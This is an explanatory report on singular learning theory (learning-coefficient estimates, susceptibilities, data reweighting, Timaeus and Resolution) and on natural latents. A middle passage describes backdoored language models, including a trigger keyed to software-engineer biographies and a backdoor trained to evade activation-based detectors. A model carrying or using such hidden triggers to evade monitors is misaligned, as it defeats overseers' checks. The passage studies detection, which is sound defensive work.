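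This is a posterior that $\beta$ flattens and $\gamma$ keeps near $w^*$. A one-weight example shows why the estimate works. If the loss is $w^2$ and $\gamma$ is negligible, $w$ follows a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average loss equals this variance, so the estimate is exactly $1/2$. The choice $\beta = 1/\log n$ comes from Watanabe's 2012 paper, which proves that the average of $nL_n(w)$ at this setting has the same leading terms as the free energy. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this result still holds when $\gamma$ confines the samples.

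To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Compute the loss gradient $\nabla L_B(w)$ on a small random batch $B$ of data.
3. Change the weights by
$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(-n\beta\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w^*-w)\right) + \text{noise of variance } \epsilon$$
where $\epsilon$ now stands for the step size.
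4. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early samples, and put the average loss of the rest into the formula.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\epsilon$ | The samples don't spread out enough, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or crash the run |
| Pull $\gamma$ | The samples drift to places with lower loss, and the estimate can be negative | The pull drowns out the shape of the loss |
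| Number of steps | The loss is still rising at the end, and the estimate is too low | Only computing time is lost |

The step size matters most. To check it, Lau and colleagues calculate how often a stricter sampler, one that rejects inaccurate steps, would have accepted the steps taken. They aim for 90 to 95%. A lower rate is a sign of numerical error, and the steps should be smaller. They also plot the loss to make sure it has levelled off, since even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. In difficult cases they recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10.

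Good settings vary widely. Lau and colleagues used a step size of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for networks with about a thousand weights and $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for those with 100 million, and ran up to 50,000 steps. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports step sizes between 0.0005 and 0.003, and at most 2,000 steps. A single estimate therefore means little when the true value is unknown, as it is for nearly all networks in practical use. Comparing estimates is more informative if the networks and settings are otherwise alike.

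### Developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training, whereas interpretability researchers usually study the finished network. Researchers save copies of the network as it trains, estimate the LLC of each, and look for periods when the estimate changes markedly. They then examine what changed inside the network. These periods may not be visible in the loss curve, because a network's internal structure can change while its loss hardly moves. Murfet and his colleagues found such stages in a small language model.

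A network in the middle of training is generally not at a local minimum, so the definition of the LLC doesn't strictly apply. The usual workaround, described in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), is to treat the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as its own small Bayesian model.

The program's larger claim is that training data shapes a network's internal structure, which in turn shapes how it behaves on inputs it has not seen. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on other inputs. Most alignment methods, including training on human feedback, work by changing the training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see this as programming the model indirectly, without knowing how a change in the data will affect its behaviour.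 They want to learn to identify the structure of a trained network, and eventually to choose data that will produce the structure they want.

Steam engines came before the theory that explains them, but Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus argues in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) that people needed a scientific understanding of the engines to prevent disasters. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the same argument, but concede that the understanding AI safety needs may be unattainable.

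### Bayesian learning is not gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe a learner that keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates all of them as the number of samples $n$ grows. Gradient descent follows a single path through the weights as the number of training steps grows. Researchers who expect phase transitions during training assume that the two processes behave alike. Murfet told Filan that this is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise calls the link to stages in ordinary training conjectural, although the theory has held up for Bayesian learning in small models.

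Some results partly connect ordinary training to the Bayesian posterior. Ordinary training computes each gradient on a small batch of data, which makes it noisy, a little like the sampling method above. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which such training eventually samples from a version of the posterior. The steps and batches must be small, and the noise must vary only slowly as the weights change. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, note that an earlier result of this kind assumed bowl-shaped minima, which neural networks don't have. Their own model allows for flat directions and predicts that late in training the weights follow a modified posterior, concentrated in the regions that gradient descent can reach.

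*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) comes closest to explaining why training might favour simple solutions. It studies gradient descent with equal noise in every direction, in the limit of a small learning rate. With the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ from the example above, a heuristic calculation suggests that weights starting on one arm of the cross wander along it until they reach the centre, the most singular point, and stay there. For a much wider class of losses, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, with a similar pull towards more singular solutions. But the paper doesn't prove that training converges to this motion. It also leaves out both the uneven noise of real training and networks with ReLU neurons, whose loss isn't smooth enough for its theorem.

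### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) rejects the objection about gradient descent, because experiments suggest that it behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Skalse instead objects that a low learning coefficient doesn't have to mean a simple function. The post describes a model for learning polynomials that, Skalse argues, would favour a complicated curve over a simpler one that fits equally well. Murfet was unsure that the coefficients in this example were as Skalse said, but agreed that such models exist.

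Lau and colleagues give a cleaner example. Take a simple function $f_1$, a random lookup table $f_2$, and a model with one weight between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w) = w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x)$$

Near $w = 0$, where the model computes the lookup table, the excess loss grows as $w^{16}$, so the learning coefficient is 1/16. At $w = 1$, where it computes the simple function, the coefficient is 1/2. A Bayesian learner with this model therefore favours the lookup table. The coefficient measures how easily a particular model can represent a function. Whether the functions it represents easily are also simple in a wider sense depends on the model.

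Skalse also objects that the theorems concern unlimited data, where classical theory already explains why models generalize. For Skalse, the real mystery is why neural networks do so well with limited data. In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam replied that the theory does address generalization, since it gives a Bayesian learner's expected error as about $\lambda/n$ when the model can represent the truth. In Murfet's view, the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many weights can generalize at all, but it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular have low learning coefficients on natural data. Murfet accepted that some writing about the theory had misled readers on this point, and now sees the theory's value in the study of phase transitions and emerging structure. Skalse agreed that it could be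 useful there.

A later essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, extends the point about limited data by noting that a tiny change in the loss can destroy exact flatness. If the loss is $w_1^2 + 10^{-8}w_2^2$, the model is regular and its true learning coefficient is 1. But with weights between −1 and 1, the second term is undetectable until $n$ approaches 100 million, and until then the model behaves as if its coefficient were 1/2. Real networks may have very many nearly flat directions, with no clear gap between those and the steep ones. Watanabe's formula could then be badly wrong for any realistic amount of data. The essay recommends treating the LLC estimate as a physical measurement, similar to a heat capacity, that can be informative about a network even where the formula fails.

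## Singular learning theory: experiments and score

An experiment can confirm a theory's prediction, show that a new measurement agrees with what researchers already knew, or produce a tool that works better than existing ones. Singular learning theory has results of all three kinds, but most are of the first two. A developer deciding how to train a model would mainly want the tools.

### Do networks learn in the predicted stages?

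If gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner, each sudden drop in loss during training should come with a rise in the local learning coefficient (LLC). In 2023, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in small autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. They also proposed that each sudden change in ordinary training has a counterpart in the Bayesian posterior.

In 2024 Timaeus and its collaborators began studying transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They mainly studied a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads (parts that look up information from earlier in the text). The LLC revealed boundaries between stages of training that the loss curve didn't show, and the stages matched patterns in the training text, such as common word pairs and repeated phrases. Versions of the LLC for single heads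 showed some heads specializing in computer code and others in ordinary prose.

In early 2025, Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next value in prompts that each contained examples of one linear rule. Networks trained on few rules memorized them, while those trained on many learned a general method. Networks trained on an intermediate number learned the general method first and later switched to memorization. The LLC of the memorizing solution rose with the number of rules, so Timaeus explains the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

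In January 2026, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They proved a version of the free energy formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, takes the place of the loss. Then they trained a 15-layer convolutional network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was always in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes, and could be anywhere in the rest. Across 25 runs, the mouse's behaviour developed like this:

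| What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

If training had stopped after about 2,000 steps in one of these runs, the mouse would have headed for the corner, although the designers wanted it to find cheese. This is a small example of the danger that training can produce a simple shortcut instead of the intended behaviour.

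The prediction held up, but Elliott and colleagues had chosen the settings under which the largest share of runs showed two transitions. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the corner-seeking stage. The proof also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best strategy earns on average from the same starting position. This holds in a grid where moves have fixed results, but not in most environments that involve chance.

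### Susceptibilities and known structure

The LLC is a single number, so it can't say which training data a network's structure came from. Susceptibilities are more detailed. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here the material is the network and the influence is a change in its training data. For a training example $z$ with loss $\ell_z$, and some quantity $\phi$ that depends on the weights, the susceptibility is

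$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi(w),\ \ell_z(w) - L(w)\right]$$

The covariance is computed over the same kind of noisy samples around the trained weights as the LLC estimate. It is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that in four samples the loss on $z$ differs from the average loss by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, while the loss on a test question is 1.85, 1.95, 2.05 and 2.15. The covariance is 0.025, so the susceptibility is −0.025. Versions of the network that do badly on $z$ also do badly on the test question, so giving $z$ more weight in training should lower the loss on the question.

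In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker and colleagues used this method on the 3-million-weight transformer. The susceptibilities separated the heads that handle common word sequences from the induction heads, which continue a phrase that has already appeared in the text. Earlier work had identified both groups, so this result was a successful check on the method.

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon and colleagues found 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns in a 14-million-weight model from Pythia, a family of openly released research models. About 51% of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a widely used interpretability tool. The clusters also stayed coherent when measured in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The unmatched clusters may be real structure that the autoencoders missed, but the match rate can't show whether they are.

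*Compressibility measures complexity* (Urdshals et al., 2026) compared the LLC with compressibility in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The two should be related because a network with a lower LLC needs fewer bits to specify its weights to a given accuracy. Timaeus studied the question with the UK AI Security Institute partly because a thief has less data to copy when a model can be compressed further. But engineers can already measure compressibility by compressing the model. The LLC would be more useful if it could show how far untried methods could compress a model.

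The most demanding check so far came from outside the program, at the University of California, Los Angeles. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that earlier work on large models had no independently identified mechanism to compare the LLC with. To work out how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets, they first disabled its parts and observed what changed, which identified 26 of its 144 components. Then they measured the loss around every component at 154 points in training.

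In the finished model, the components with the highest LLC estimates tended to be those whose removal changed the predictions most. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.16 for brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's curvature (how steeply the loss rises around its weights) correlated at 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own importance with the median for the whole model. Much of the agreement therefore came from a trend that all the components shared.

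Ji and colleagues also found that, under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. When they kept the samples in the region where predictions stayed the same, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate, and the leading correction was typically about 0.03%. In that region, the LLC estimate is almost exactly half the effective number of well-determined weights, a measure David MacKay proposed in 1992.

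This seriously challenges the claim that singular geometry explains what the estimates show. But it comes from one model and one artificial task, and a measurement can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong about why it works.

### Tracing behaviour and detecting backdoors

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more. The classical version requires inverting the matrix of the loss's second derivatives (the Hessian), which is impossible when some directions are flat. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inversion with a covariance, which susceptibilities also use. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, their method linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracks these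 influences through the stages of training and checks them in a toy model by leaving out examples.

The real test is to retrain a network on different data and see whether the predicted change occurs. Kreer and colleagues report that their method matches the best existing ones on this test and often beats strong competitors. It needs less computation than the leading alternative, EK-FAC, for a few questions or for word-by-word analysis, but more for large batches of questions. They concede that nobody has a rigorous way to choose the sampler's settings, although these partly define what the method measures.

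A team at the University of Melbourne turned the idea into a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe how it works:

1. Collect a small set of inputs on which the model is known to work normally.
2. Sample many slightly changed versions of the model.
3. Record how the loss on each trusted input varies across these versions.
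4. Do the same for a new input, treating the model's own answer as correct.
5. Flag the new input if its losses don't rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs.

They tested it on 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, using a scale on which a defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The detector averaged 0.93, and the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. When attackers had tampered with only 0.1% of the training data, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59.

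The results with language models were more striking. In one test, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had a backdoor triggered by any user whose biography implied that they were a software engineer. The detector scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best of four existing detectors scored 0.76. It also scored 1.00 on a backdoor trained to evade the usual kind of detector, which looks at a network's internal activity. The best detector of that kind scored 0.91.

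This is the clearest case of a tool from the program beating existing methods. It needs more computation than its rivals, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a less demanding detector. They study planted backdoors because nobody can reliably produce models that become deceptive naturally, and the detector may do worse on those. It is also hard to say how much the theory contributed. The sampling method comes from singular learning theory, but the paper explains the detector's success by ordinary curvature, since a hidden mechanism has to use weights that barely affect normal behaviour or people would notice it.

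### Steering a network by choosing its data

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a network, researchers should be able to work backwards from the effect they want. Murfet's group calls this patterning. It collects the susceptibilities into a matrix $\chi$, with one row for each quantity of interest and one column for each training example. For a desired change $d\mu$ in those quantities, it gives example $j$ the weight

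$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\left(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\right)_j$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired effect, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, first tried to control induction heads in the 3-million-weight transformer. They trained four models at each of four settings, in which the words most closely tied to these heads counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. The heads hardly formed when those words counted for nothing. When the words counted four times as much, the heads formed sooner, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. The method worked as intended, but this wasn't a hard test, because a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases if training doesn't reward it.

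Their other experiment was harder. A transformer had to tell whether a string of parentheses was properly nested. The training data also allowed a shortcut, which was to check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal. Strings such as "))((" reveal which rule a network has learned, and the data contained none. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find extra training examples that should favour one rule over the other, then trained 100 networks on each version of the data. On the revealing strings, average accuracy was:

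- 31% with the original data
- 0.4% with examples meant to favour the shortcut
- 50% with examples meant to favour proper nesting

Both changes went in the intended direction, but only the first worked for the predicted reason. The examples favouring nesting should have raised the LLC of the shortcut, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the theory, which describes very small changes.

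By September 2026, researchers had applied the method to models of a practical size. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) worked with a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot on the scores. Such models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, even when these are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained one from Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 pairs of answers, measured the susceptibilities and retrained it with new weights. Their main benchmark, RM-Bench, has an easy part, where the better answer is also longer or more formatted, and a hard part, where it is plainer.

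| Accuracy (%) | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| RM-Bench, equal style | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| RewardBench 2 (another benchmark) | 77.4 | 76.0 |

After patterning, the reward model relied less on style but didn't become better at judging answers overall. Patterning gained 14.2 points on the hard part, about the same as the 13.2 points that SteerRM, the closest existing method, gained on a different reward model. SteerRM needs no training, while patterning took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips just to estimate the susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues used both benchmarks to choose their settings, so neither is a fully independent test.

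Patterning does have the advantage of showing where a side effect comes from. With the new weights, accuracy fell by 44 points on easy questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had reduced the weights of these pairs to discourage length. Restoring their weights cut the loss to 13 points and kept the gain on the hard part intact.

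The weights also worked for other models in the same family without new measurements, adding 16.0 points on the hard part for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B. They added only 2.8 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A developer might therefore be able to measure a small model and apply the results to a larger, closely related one. The theory doesn't guarantee any of these results, because it covers only tiny changes to the data. These changes were so large that about 5% of the weights became negative, which the team handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

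### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. It expected to apply its methods to models with tens of billions of weights during 2025, and to show concrete safety improvements in leading models within 6 to 12 months. Progress was slower. Even the Gemma experiment, in September 2026, measured susceptibilities in a 9-billion-weight model and only reused the results on the 27-billion-weight model.

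In 2026, Timaeus's leaders joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. The founders include Murfet, Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and was the institute's chief scientist. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, with a large office in Berkeley. Singular learning theory is one of several research directions, and the others under consideration include debate, heuristic arguments and game theory. The founders are counting on AI to do much of the research.

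Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, with a grant of $160 million. Of this, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. The grant is over a thousand times Timaeus's first budget, but it is weak evidence for singular learning theory because it pays for Resolution's whole portfolio.

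None of the experiments seems to have changed how a developer trained a deployed model. Resolution's founders write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet succeeded in "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale". This includes Timaeus, so the program has no safety benefit yet. They also expect that singular learning theory might show when and how to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They hope that debate and similar methods will provide that.

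The merger makes future success harder to attribute. If debate researchers at Resolution start using susceptibilities, their work will no longer count as outside use because they will be colleagues of the founders.

### Score in December 2026

This section scores the claim that researchers can make small random changes to a trained network's weights to learn how its training data shaped it, accurately enough to predict how training on different data would change it. The hope for safety is that developers will use these predictions to choose data that make a model generalize as they intend.

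| Trait | Score | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical contact | 2 | Susceptibilities predict a mechanism in a widely used model on natural text, and disabling parts of the model confirms it | Replications succeed only when researchers tune the sampler after seeing the results |
| Modest scope | 2 | A practical test of whether the sampler has stayed near the trained network and covered its surroundings | Simpler methods match the detector and the data weights, leaving only the larger plan to control generalization |
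| Closeness to real training | 2 | A theorem that links susceptibilities to the optimizers developers use | Retraining large models on reweighted data often has effects unrelated to the predicted ones |

For empirical contact, the lower score is safer than a 3. The experiments on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 could justify a 3 because people use those models, but they measured only behaviour. The tests of internal structure used research models, and in the most careful test the agreement nearly disappeared on natural text. Several experiments also relied on settings that the researchers had chosen for good results.

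For modest scope, the claim is useful without the rest of the program, because the Melbourne detector would still catch backdoors if phase transitions turned out to be unimportant. The score is not a 3 because the estimates depend on a sampler that has no guarantees for large networks and strayed too far in Pythia-1B. Watanabe's free energy formula alone would earn a 3, but a funder would be paying for much more than that.

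Closeness to real training gets a 2 because the method uses a network's actual weights and data but replaces the optimizer with a Bayesian posterior. The parentheses and Gemma experiments suggest that the posterior often gives the right direction for a change in the data. But in the parentheses experiment, one of the two changes worked for a reason the theory hadn't predicted.

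## Natural latents and the natural abstraction hypothesis

Singular learning theory may help researchers find structure in a network, but it doesn't show whether that structure matches any concept people have. People state what they want in their own concepts. A developer who asks an AI system to keep patients healthy needs it to have something close to the human concept of health, and probably needs to find that concept in the network. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth put forward in 2021, gives a reason to expect such matches. It combines three claims:

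1. The world allows short summaries. Whatever a system's details reveal about distant parts of the world fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
2. People use these summaries as their everyday concepts.
3. A wide variety of minds, including AI systems, learn and use roughly the same summaries.

The standard example is a gas in a box. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, points out that every collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their velocities. Soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for forecasting, whether the forecaster is a human or a superintelligence.

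The gas example is good evidence for the first claim, and for the second in the case of temperature. It is much weaker evidence about concepts like "dog" or "harm". One claim can also be true without the other, since an AI might predict the world as well as people do but store the information in a form nobody recognizes.

### The two conditions and the theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the hypothesis into mathematics. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, as a disease explains symptoms. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it meets two conditions:

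- Mediation: for anyone who knows $\Lambda$, the observations are independent, so that $P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either observation alone determines the latent, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Suppose two computers each hold 20 random bits. The first ten are the same on both, and the rest are unrelated. The ten shared bits are a natural latent. Nine of them would fail mediation, because the tenth would still correlate the two computers' bits. All 20 bits from one computer would fail redundancy, because the other computer has only half of them. A natural latent is always the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, so any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other.

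The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latents, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$, which both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$, whichever such latent Bob uses, if and only if $\Lambda_A$ is natural.

One direction has a short proof. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as a latent, since anyone who knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about $X_2$ by looking at $X_1$ again. The guarantee therefore requires $\Lambda_A$ to be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument, $\Lambda_A$ must also be a function of $X_2$, so it satisfies redundancy.

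For the other direction, we can think of $\Lambda_B$ as the only channel between the two observations. Each observation determines $\Lambda_A$, so $\Lambda_A$ is part of what they have in common. Everything they have in common passes through $\Lambda_B$, so $\Lambda_B$ must contain $\Lambda_A$.

Real latents meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem also has a version with errors in bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$. It is 0 if $X$ determines $Y$, and 1 if $Y$ is still a fair coin toss. The conditional mutual information $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ is what the observations still reveal about each other to someone who knows $\Lambda$. Then

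$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2)$$

The left side is how far Bob's latent falls short of determining Alice's. The right side adds Bob's mediation error to Alice's two redundancy errors. If each error is 0.01 bits, the shortfall is at most 0.03 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows that ordinary information theory is enough. One way to do it is:

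1. Split the uncertainty about $\Lambda_A$ into a part that $X_1$ would remove and a part that it would leave. The part it leaves is at most $H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1)$.
2. The part it removes, $I(\Lambda_A; X_1 \mid \Lambda_B)$, can't be more than $X_1$ reveals about $\Lambda_A$ and $X_2$ together. That is $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B)$ plus whatever $X_1$ reveals about $\Lambda_A$ to someone who already knows $X_2$ and $\Lambda_B$.
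3. This last amount is at most $H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2)$, because nobody can learn more about $\Lambda_A$ than they don't yet know.

### How much the guarantee covers

Bob can use $X_1$ as a latent, which also shows how weak the guarantee is. If $X_1$ is the left half of a photograph, Bob may have only memorized its pixels. Alice's concept "dog" is still a function of Bob's latent, but computing it means recognizing a dog from raw pixels. The theorem sets no limit on how hard this translation may be. It guarantees that the information is present, but a developer needs it in a form that people can find.

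Wentworth and Lorell argue informally for a stronger claim. A mind that can pass only a little information between its parts should tend to store the smallest mediator, and a mind that has to cope with missing inputs should tend to track whatever is redundant. A natural latent fits both descriptions. The argument is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, and the hypothesis's third claim depends on it more than on the theorem. In a 2025 update, Wentworth concedes that we can learn a lot from the mathematics about the information that systems need to pass around, but much less about how they represent it.

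Alice and Bob must also agree exactly on the probabilities of the observations. In the discussion of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem can fail when the agreement is only approximate. They have a variant based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, which avoids this problem. But the requirement is still a problem for ordinary models, because an AI that predicts something much better than people do doesn't agree with them about it.

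### A thousand flips of a coin

Suppose a coin's bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and 1,000 flips are split into two halves of 500. The halves are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because either half alone gives the bias to within about $\sqrt{0.25/500} \approx 0.02$.

The fit is less impressive when measured in bits. The two halves share about 3.4 bits of information, but after someone has seen one half, the other still adds roughly half a bit of information about the bias, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate and $\tfrac12\log_2 2 = \tfrac12$. The same half bit would remain with a million flips, but the shared information grows with the number of flips, so the error shrinks relative to it.

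No finite number of flips can determine the bias exactly, so a latent that passes the redundancy test has to be coarser. Approximate errors for the two halves of 500 are:

| Latent | Redundancy error for each half (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, which carries no information | 0 | 3.4 |
| Whether the bias is above 1/2 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| Which of ten equal ranges the bias is in | 0.44 | 0.63 |
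| The exact bias | Infinite | 0 |

The ten ranges are a reasonable compromise, and people make a similar one when they call a coin "fair" or "heavily loaded".

Wentworth and Lorell check their inequality with larger batches of 1,000 flips each. They ask whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question. The true figure is about 0.04 bits.

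### Two coins with no natural latent

Exact natural latents are rare because the condition $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ requires some feature of one observation to always match a feature of the other. Suppose two fair coins show the same face 89% of the time. All four combinations of faces can occur, so a function of the first coin that always equals a function of the second must be constant. A constant explains none of the correlation, so these coins have no exact natural latent.

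Approximation doesn't help much here, because the error is as large as the correlation the latent was supposed to explain. The coins share half a bit of information, so a constant latent has a mediation error of half a bit. A latent that copies one coin mediates perfectly, but anyone who sees only the other coin is left with half a bit of uncertainty about the latent. Harwood and Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, searched numerically for better deterministic latents over pairs of fair coins and found none.

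Many pairs of symptoms or opinions are probably more like these coins than like the matching bit strings. Grouping observations can help. One answer on a personality test is a poor guide to another, but each half of a long test may give nearly the same overall score. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping because it usually makes their error bounds much better. But whether a concept counts as natural then depends on how the data are grouped, and two agents have to agree on a grouping before the theorem applies to them.

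### The proof that failed

The redundancy condition has an older, weaker form, which requires only that $X_2$ add no information about $\Lambda$ once you know $X_1$, and vice versa. Suppose a mirror fogs up and your goose pimples disappear at the same temperature. Seeing one of these signs gives you as much information about the temperature as seeing both, but not enough to know exactly what it is. Latents that meet the weaker condition are called stochastic, and those that meet the strict one are called deterministic.

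Stochastic natural latents are hard to translate between agents, because if Alice adds a private coin toss to hers, the result is still natural by the weaker definition, but Bob can't know how the coin landed. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell avoided this problem by assuming that the two agents' latents are connected only through the observations. To drop that assumption, they wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most a small multiple of the stochastic one's.

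In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. Four months later they closed the offer with their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). It relied on a lemma from their *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The lemma replaces the latent with a random draw from its distribution given $X_2$ alone, and they claimed that redundancy errors of at most $\epsilon$ would grow to no more than $9\epsilon$.

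Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the prize. Instead they worked through the published proof, hoping to improve the bound, and after about 20 hours found that the lemma was wrong. With Lorell's help, they constructed cases in which the error grows without limit. For a while, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that this was fatal to a large part of their theory. On 31 October, Lorell (2025) published a partial repair, which proves a similar lemma using a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

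Harwood and Gillen also spent months looking for counterexamples to the full conjecture. They found no case where the best deterministic latent had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. In January 2026 they suggested that an automated prover might settle the question within a year or two.

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell released a proof after about a month of work with AI models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Others soon used AI models to reduce the constant to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than 1.948.

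The size of the constant matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 1,771 allows the deterministic latent an error of nearly 18 bits, which is too large to be useful. A constant of 96 allows about 1 bit, and a constant of 2 would allow 0.02 bits.

The translation theorem uses only the strict definition, so it was unaffected by the failed proof, which concerned how often that definition applies. The episode is fairly reassuring about the mathematics, since outsiders read the proof closely enough to show that it failed, and its authors marked it as invalid and worked on it until they had a replacement.

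### What people have found in trained networks

A proper test of the theorem's conditions would need two networks that give nearly the same probabilities to, say, the left and right halves of images. Researchers would look inside one network for a variable that either half alone determines and that accounts for the correlation between the halves. They would measure the errors in bits, then check whether the other network's variables determine that variable. Wentworth and Lorell suggest an easier way to find stochastic latents by searching a dataset for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. Nobody seems to have reported either test on a large network.

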